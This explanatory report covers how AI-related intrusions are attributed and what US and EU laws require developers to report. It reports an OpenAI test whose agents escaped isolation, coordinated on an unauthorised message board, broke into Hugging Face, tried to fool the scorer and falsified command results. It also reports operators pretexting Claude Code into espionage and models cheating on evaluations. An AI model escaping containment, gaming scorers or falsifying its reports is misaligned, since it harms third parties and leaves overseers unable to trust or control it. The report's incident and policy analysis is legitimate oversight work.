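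By the definitions used here, the intruders gained unauthorised access and then misused the machines. They may also have exfiltrated weights, depending on whether they copied the files or could only open them. The unauthorised access was visible because the machines were running an unexpected job and their owner knew what should be there. The same job would have been harder to spot on a shared service running thousands of customers' jobs.

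The damage had already spread to Fireworks' customers. Notion, which makes note and document software, said that attackers had obtained transcripts of some users' conversations with its AI assistant, and it cut its connection to Fireworks on 3 November. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, traced its own incident to an access key it had given to Fireworks. An intruder used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious add-on of the kind programmers install. Cursor warned its customers on 30 October and blocked the last activity it found on 1 November, eight days after Fireworks had detected the workload.

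## How an incident is traced to those responsible

Fireworks AI could describe what intruders did on its machines in October 2026, but it has not identified them. To attribute an incident, investigators start with the account or machine that carried out the act and look for the operator who controlled it. They then try to establish which organisation the operator worked for, whether a state was behind it, and what the purpose was. Each step needs its own evidence, and many investigations identify only the account.

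| Rung | Supporting evidence | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Account or machine | Login records, network addresses, the access key used | Many people share the same proxy; the owner resold access; a thief stole the key |
| Operator | Reused aliases, payment details, careless mistakes | Several people share an alias; someone planted another person's name |
| Organisation | Staff profiles, internal documents, machines it owns | An employee acted alone; an intruder controlled the organisation's machines |
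| State | Targets that serve its interests, overlap with its earlier operations | A contractor acted on its own initiative; another state copied the methods; the tools are in common use |
| Purpose | Instructions, plans, what the operator did with the results | Lawful research or security testing would leave the same traces |

### Clues that mislead

A stolen access key leads investigators to its owner rather than to the thief, as in the ShinyHunters case, so attackers' own mistakes are better evidence. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate using the alias frkoo exposed the address of a staging server, the access tokens of several Telegram bots and a password in a proxy's settings. Such details link accounts more firmly than a shared VPN address does. But several people can use one alias, and the police need a legal name to arrest someone.

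Skilled intruders also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a fragment resembling the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that the fragment was a forgery, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

AI is weakening some of the older clues to who carried out an attack. Investigators used to treat skill as a sign of a state's resources, but Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, because one person with a model can now do work that once took a team. In a Russian espionage case that Anthropic labels GTG-20006, AI agents rebuilt the intruders' malware whenever a security product detected it. If a group's code keeps changing, investigators will find it harder to recognise the group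 by its code.

Linking an organisation to a state is also hard. In 2024 someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for the country's police and intelligence services. American prosecutors later alleged that i-Soon sometimes worked on orders and sometimes chose its own targets, then tried to sell the stolen data to the government. An investigator who traced a break-in to i-Soon would still not know whether any official had asked for it.

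### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence analysts distinguish how likely a conclusion is from how much confidence they have in it. The American agencies' written standard defines "likely" as a 55 to 80% probability and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. Confidence describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst may think something very likely but have little confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant. AI companies have no common standard and rarely define these words.

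Anthropic writes that its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting that links the intruders to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service. "Consistent with" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the same evidence could also fit other groups. The case for Russian espionage rests more on the targets, which included Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, and on an operator who spoke Russian.

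Investigators can also become overconfident by counting related clues separately. Suppose an investigator initially thinks an operation is equally likely to have been run by a state or by someone else, then finds four clues, each three times as common in state operations as in others. If the clues are independent, the odds that a state was responsible become 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. But if all four follow from a single fact, such as the operators having office jobs, they count as one clue, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%.

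### Why purpose is hardest to establish

The same act can serve several purposes, and the people who carry it out may not know what their employer wants. The Hindustan Times article *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it could not be certain of the ultimate purpose of the biology research it had flagged.

One researcher, who was redesigning toxins under a national research programme, told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which bacterial toxin and which viral protein he was working on. Anthropic said an author writing up therapeutic work in good faith would not do this. The request is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but scientists also hide details to protect a patent or to keep rivals from publishing first.

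The military institute in the chikungunya case is ambiguous too. Military laboratories do weapons research in some countries, but they also develop vaccines, since soldiers catch tropical diseases. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the laboratory grew, who paid for it and what happened to the results. A model provider cannot learn most of this from conversations, even with complete records of them.

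### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations. It called the group GTG-1002, for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it finds abusing AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. The operators had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did not name the victims, so outsiders could not ask them about the attacks.

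Anthropic's statements about who was responsible vary in strength. In its public summary, it claims "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored. The longer report published with the summary states the attribution as fact, without giving a level of confidence or the grounds for it. In September 2026 the company called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "likely" leaves up to a 45% chance of being wrong, which few readers would infer from "high confidence".

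In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence for the attribution that he could not disclose.

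The working hours and the holiday suggest people with office jobs in China, who could work for the state or for a private contractor. The targets are better evidence of a state's interest, though a contractor hoping to sell secrets to the state might choose the same ones. The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest clue, if the group used servers that only one earlier group had controlled. Outsiders most need to see this evidence, because a rented server may pass from one customer to another.

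Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces, such as network addresses, web domains and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that others can use to recognise the same intruders. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article published by the University of Melbourne, calls these indicators hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing to act on. A consultant quoted by The Stack said the report lacked even an "attribution hint". The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

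Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This may have protected some targets, but it did not let independent researchers compare the infrastructure with that of earlier Chinese operations. Anthropic had a partial excuse for publishing few technical details, because it could see only what the group did through Claude, and the group relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools. But if Anthropic found overlapping infrastructure, it must have had some technical details to compare.

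There were also doubts about how much of the work Claude had done, which Anthropic put at 80 to 90%. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for coming forward, but said it was unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. A day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second. This was a large error in a document that readers had to take on trust, though it did not concern who was responsible.

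Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned whether Chinese state hackers engaged in ordinary espionage would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. They may simply have wanted Claude because it worked well. Anthropic's later reports say that Chinese companies, scientists and surveillance contractors have also gone to some trouble to gain access to it.

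Later publications have added little technical evidence about GTG-1002. MITRE's entry lists the group's techniques but no indicators, and the entry's data file, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's own report as the source for them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses techniques across all 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, which does not help anyone recognise one group. For GTG-20006, by contrast, Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators and named the malware. It also noted that Microsoft had, two months earlier, described the group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, so another company also had evidence. No comparable public evidence appears to exist for GTG-1002. What Klein disclosed makes a Chinese origin plausible, but the claim that the state sponsored the group still depends mostly on evidence that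 Anthropic has kept private.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face published an account of its July 2026 break-in before OpenAI identified itself as the organisation responsible. The agents that broke in came from an OpenAI security test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards switched off and tried to isolate them from the internet. They got out, used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and entered part of Hugging Face's production systems.

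| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software server and shuts it down. Security tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account without knowing who was responsible |
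| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a match |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an openly published Chinese model, on their own machines, which helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Dubach, summarising a later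 technical timeline from Hugging Face, puts the total at 17,613 and dates the first recovered action to 9 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. This suggested a possible connection, though two unrelated intruders can steal the same credential. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, and it is very unlikely that all three matches would be a coincidence.

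The match also depended on luck. The alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a worried customer. Publication also helped, because it meant OpenAI already knew that Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when it found the credentials.

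### What the victim could have established alone

Hugging Face established how the intruder got in, which credentials it took and that an automated system carried out the intrusion. It correctly guessed that the system was built on software for security research. It could not tell which model was involved, and wrongly suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly published model without restrictions. According to OpenAI, the main model was an internal prototype not intended for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

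The server name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI eventually. OpenAI does not say in its account when Hugging Face found the name, or whether its staff had recognised it by 16 July. Even if they had, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that a criminal had broken into OpenAI and was attacking from there. Only OpenAI had the records showing that its own test had started the agents.

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police, who could have demanded records from the companies whose services the intruder used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He could be fairly sure of that only because OpenAI had explained the test.

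Knowing which organisation was responsible did not settle who inside it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communications with one another were. The company did not publish this until 26 August, about five weeks after it had accepted responsibility.

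### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

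Even with this evidence, accounts of the agents' purpose differ. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Fortune (2026) also reported that they were looking for answers, and quoted Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted credentials or shared computing infrastructure. There were hundreds of agents, and they could have had different motives.

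In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified the results of commands they had run. The investigators found only small, easily noticed examples and saw no successful change to the original source of the transcripts. A victim or court relying on an operator's logs would need them checked for tampering, because agents with enough access might alter the logs as well as the target.

The investigators describe their terms in unusual detail:

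- They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI later gave them more complete data after they pointed out gaps.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Its own investigation, the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own systems were outside their remit.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. The investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where their report says so.
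- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which did much of the analysis and were often unreliable.
- They had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

The investigators also admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved during those days, and it contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' motives on one point. It did not independently check when OpenAI should have noticed, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that.

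### Physical and digital traces

Laboratory analysis can reveal part of the history of seized uranium. The proportions of its isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses, show how enriched it is and whether it has been in a reactor. Impurities can point to a particular industrial process. A laboratory can also estimate when the uranium was last purified, because uranium-234 decays slowly into thorium-230, which chemical purification removes. About 2.8 new thorium atoms then form each year for every million atoms of uranium-234, so a sample with 28 per million was purified about ten years ago, provided that the process removed all the thorium.

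To identify the plant that nuclear material came from, analysts also need samples or records from possible sources for comparison. In 1999 Bulgarian customs officers found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a car at the Romanian border. American scientists established that it came from reprocessed reactor fuel and dated the reprocessing to 1993, but their published analysis did not identify the plant. A successful match shows where the material came from, but not who stole it or who was going to buy it.

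A copied model file carries no record of how it was taken. Every exact copy contains the same data, and anyone can change the date attached to the file. Comparing the weights can show whose model it is, but not how it got out. A watermark, like the one in Mistral's "miqu" model, may show which customer received the copy, but it would be the same whether an employee of that customer leaked the file or an outsider stole it.

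Evidence of how a file was copied is mostly in the logs of the machines it passed through. Those logs belong to different companies, some of which delete them after a few weeks. Investigators may therefore have much less time than they would with stolen uranium, which a laboratory can examine years after the theft.

### Who can check an attribution

Companies that receive private indicators can compare them with their own records, but they may be bound by confidentiality agreements and seldom publish their disagreements. Governments can compare a company's claim with intercepted communications and other secret intelligence. Their confirmation gives the public a second organisation's judgement, but not necessarily more evidence to examine. Criminal trials can test claims more rigorously, because defence lawyers can challenge the records and the people who interpreted them. However, China does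 not extradite its citizens, so American cases against its state hackers rarely reach trial.

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the causes of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to run these investigations, or at least review them. Such investigations would help most with incidents in a company's own systems, where the transcripts hold most of the evidence, and would do less to identify an outside customer who used a stolen account.

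Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that companies should not be able to choose how much they explain. They want officials to be able to investigate, with help from outside auditors, and to set rules on what a report must contain. In July they asked, among other things, how OpenAI had detected the break-in and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. OpenAI answered both questions in August, at least in part, but it did so voluntarily. The proposal would also protect companies' confidential information, which might make them more willing to hand over logs, though the public would still have to rely on the officials' conclusions.

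In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed handling accusations against states through an international consortium of technical experts and academics that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Governments would not be members. Such a body might have given a more credible answer about GTG-1002 than Anthropic could give alone. But it would have needed Anthropic's account records and probably the victims' logs, and neither Anthropic nor the victims would have had to provide them.

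## What AI laws require developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to officials. The consortium that RAND proposed in 2017 could only have asked companies for their records. Few of the incidents made public in 2026 appear to meet the American laws' conditions for reporting. Under those laws, for example, the theft of a model's weights does not have to be reported unless someone is hurt.

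### The duties side by side

California acted first, with SB 53. The law applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

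New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had wanted California's 15-day reporting deadline, but legislators secured one of 72 hours. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The details below come from the bill that rewrote the act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

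Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which a law firm summarises in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, summarises the Code's reporting rules in its assessment of AI companies.

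| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
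| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Determination that one has occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident, or reasonable suspicion of it |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of incident |
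| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | The same | The same | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, corrective steps, root cause |
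| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Published | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Anonymised annual summary from 2029 | No summary required |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; AI Office can fine from 2 August 2026 |

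A model trained on 8,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip doing an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would fall between the two computing thresholds. Its training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU would presume that it carries systemic risk, while the three states would not count it as a frontier model.

In California and New York, every frontier developer must report, but the state can fine only large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. These fines are small relative to revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is about $1 million, or 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million.

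SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious bodily injury. The National Law Review describes it as applying when an incident involves either, but if a model has already caused a death and the danger has passed, the developer has 15 days. The urgent notice goes to the police or another suitable safety agency, not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services.

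### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states share one definition, which covers four kinds of incident.

Developers must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". They therefore don't have to report a theft with no known victim, however capable the model. The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered theft of weights and unauthorised use of a model when nobody was hurt, provided that the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version dropped both provisions.

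A developer must also report harm that results when a *catastrophic risk* materialises. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

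The condition about human oversight excludes much of the misuse in developers' threat reports. If criminals used Claude to do $2 billion of damage but chose the targets and approved the main steps themselves, Anthropic could argue that people had overseen the attack. In a campaign like GTG-1002, the duty to report might depend on how much of the work the human operators did, which Anthropic and its critics disputed.

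The "single incident" condition has a similar effect on fraud. A thousand scams that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without reaching the threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU regime by Gomez and colleagues, who found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that are too small individually and no duty to report near misses.

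Developers must report loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The law sets no minimum severity, so one broken arm could be enough. It also doesn't define "loss of control". If an agent kept running after its operators tried to stop it, then injured a patient by disrupting hospital equipment, the developer would clearly have to report it. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report an agent that hurt someone by following a badly written instruction.

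The deception part of the definition is the only one that does not require harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The condition does not cover a person who opens accounts with false papers or a model that lies to a customer.

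The part of SB 53 that protects employees who raise concerns uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers theft of weights that results in damage to property or its loss. This protects more employees but does not widen the developer's duty to report. An employer could not lawfully punish an engineer who guards the weights for reporting a theft to the Attorney General if she had reasonable cause to believe that the theft created a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's law has no such protection.

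### What the European rules add

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention theft of weights.

Signatories of the Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include exfiltration of the weights and cyberattacks. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

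According to the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must then update the authorities every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documents for at least five years. It must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report incidents to it. SB 53 has no comparable list of sources to monitor.

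A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, could argue that a theft with no known victims is not a serious incident under the Act itself. The AI Office might reply that the Code is the best guide to what Article 55 requires, but the European rule on stolen weights still depends heavily on a voluntary document. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a similar split between the Act, which gives relatively little attention to malicious use of AI agents, and the Code, which demands extensive measures to prevent it.

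### How the rules apply to particular incidents

If a developer discovers on a Monday that someone copied the weights of its best model over the weekend, SB 53 does not require it to report the theft, though other laws or its contracts may. If the thief later used the copy to injure someone, the duty to report under SB 53 would begin once the developer discovered the connection, which it might never do. A signatory to the Code would have until Saturday to tell the AI Office about the theft.

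Other parts of SB 53 could still apply. A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights, and it can be fined for breaking its own framework. If the framework promises to notify the government of thefts, failing to do so would be a violation. A Future of Life Institute assessment, whose newest entries date from October 2025, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A frontier developer also may not make a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer that had lost its weights could therefore break the law by announcing that they were safe, although it could lawfully say nothing.

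The incident in which a group of hobbyists used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access also falls outside the American definition, because the group used a hosted model and nobody has reported that it reached the weights or hurt anyone. Under the European rules, whether the incident must be reported depends on whether the breach was serious. The group was small and built simple websites, but Anthropic had restricted the model because of what it could do to other people's software, and someone else might have used the same route for an attack. If the breach qualified, the five-day reporting period would have started when Anthropic learned of it, no later than 21 April, when Bloomberg published its report.

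Mass distillation probably falls outside both regimes. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba did not involve taking the model's weights. The American rule on deception does not apply either, because the account holders were deceptive, not the model. The European category of cybersecurity breaches fits poorly when a paying customer breaks the terms by training on the model's answers. Where resellers used stolen access keys, the theft of the keys might count as a breach, but the developer would be reporting that theft rather than the collection of answers.

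The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the hardest case. Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force, and Arnold and Llerena examined whether it applied. The incident injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the rule on deception could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The rule exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but this one arguably wasn't, since OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena were most doubtful that the break-in demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, as the rule requires, because any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm to some extent.

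Evidence published later strengthens the case for a duty to report. The falsified command results Wijk and colleagues found in August make deception more plausible, and the agents' coordination is at least some evidence of increased risk. But these findings came out 37 days after OpenAI matched the attack to its own agents, when California's 15-day deadline had passed. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report with new information, but only after it has filed one.

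An earlier event shows how much the length of the deadline can matter. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been 20 July, after the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A 72-hour deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the break-in. A report might not have prevented it, since SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to stop a test.

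The break-in looks like a reportable cyberattack under the Code, and five days from the match would have been 25 July. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI said the main model was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI could have argued that the rules did not cover the prototype, although the Hugging Face attack was arguably more alarming because the public had no access to the model.

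SB 53 did not apply to Claude's three break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, because Claude injured nobody and was not deceiving Anthropic. If the attacks were serious enough for the Code, Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report them, five days after identifying them. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents over ten evaluation runs. The institute is not a frontier developer, so the American duty to report would fall on the model's developer, if it learned of the incident.

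### China and other jurisdictions

The American definition mostly leaves out ordinary misuse, such as a scam written with a chatbot, but Chinese law covers it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 14 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services requires a provider to remove unlawful content promptly, adjust its model where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. Separate rules on *deep synthesis*, the Chinese term for AI-generated or altered media, require providers to keep records and report illegal content to the internet regulator.

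The institute notes that these duties concern control of information and are not directly connected to catastrophic risks. They also show a drawback of requiring companies to report users. Because Chinese law forbids some political speech, a duty to report unlawful content may require a provider to report a critic of the government as well as a fraudster. A democratic country that required companies to report misuse would have a narrower list of offences, but officials could still receive many innocent people's conversations, as the earlier example with 100,000 false flags suggests.

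Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Reporting duties mostly use channels from regimes set up for other purposes, so they fall on companies those regimes already supervised, such as online platforms, rather than on model developers.

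That leaves a gap when the developer is abroad. A bank may have to tell its regulator that an AI system failed, but it usually can't explain why, and the foreign company that trained the model has no duty to report in the bank's country. These countries could still require foreign developers to report, as the EU does, although a country with a small market would have less leverage if a company refused.

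### Must the evidence come before the report?

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the American laws is that they work against the purpose of reporting. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and reporting is supposed to narrow that gap. But a developer may have to investigate for weeks to find out whether a model deceived it or whether an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. If the law requires a report only once those facts are established, officials learn least about the incidents that are hardest to understand. Making mass harm a condition for reporting is also a flaw, because everyone would already know about a disaster that killed more than 50 people.

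New York and Illinois partly address this by requiring a report once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable event has occurred. This helps when a developer is unsure whether an event happened, but less when it knows the event happened and is unsure whether the event meets the legal conditions.

Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 70% chance that a model deceived them, a 70% chance that the episode falls outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and a 70% chance that it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. If the three conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 34% (0.7³). The staff could think each condition was probably met and still conclude that the incident was probably not reportable. Lawyers could argue over whether 34% supports a reasonable belief, and the developer would be the first to decide.

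Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report theft of weights and loss of control even if no harm resulted. Arnold and Llerena would reserve the present, narrower categories for more demanding disclosures, and let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as it learns more. However, "unexpected" is vague, and a company could say that it had expected almost anything. A list of specific events, such as theft of weights or an agent leaving its test environment, would leave less room for argument.

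Opponents of a broader trigger can object that it would burden companies. SB 53's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A report needs little more than a date, a reason and a short description, but a company would want lawyers to check it, and the engineers who knew the facts might be busy containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full account once the incident is over, with periodic reports for less urgent events. The objection about small companies is also weaker because the law covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

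Over-reporting is a more serious problem. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If a developer ran 100,000 tests a month and its models cheated in 1% of them, a duty to report every attempt would produce 1,000 reports a month, and officials could miss an important one. A monthly summary of such events would be more useful than separate reports. Known thefts of frontier weights are rare, so a duty to report them would add few reports.

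California's deadline starts when the developer *discovers* an incident, which can also discourage companies from searching their transcripts, since those that don't search have less to report. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only because it searched the records of its own tests. A competitor that didn't search might have had similar incidents and no duty to report them. The reasonable-belief standard reduces this advantage only slightly, because a company that avoids looking also avoids learning the facts that would support a belief. The Code reduces it more by requiring companies to monitor outside sources.

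California's legislators found that incident reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response if disclosed. A report on stolen weights could show another thief how to steal them, and an office that held many such reports would be a target for spies. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules to assure companies that their intellectual property and other private information would be protected. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already exchange information on unauthorised access to frontier models, though it found the details unclear.

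The agencies' limited powers are the best reason to doubt that a broader reporting trigger would be enough. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but gives it no power to demand logs or question staff, and only the Attorney General can sue. Arnold and Llerena accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security matters, and they want state agencies to pass reports on to the federal government. SB 53 allows this, but some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of their internal use of models, which Arnold and Llerena find hard to justify.

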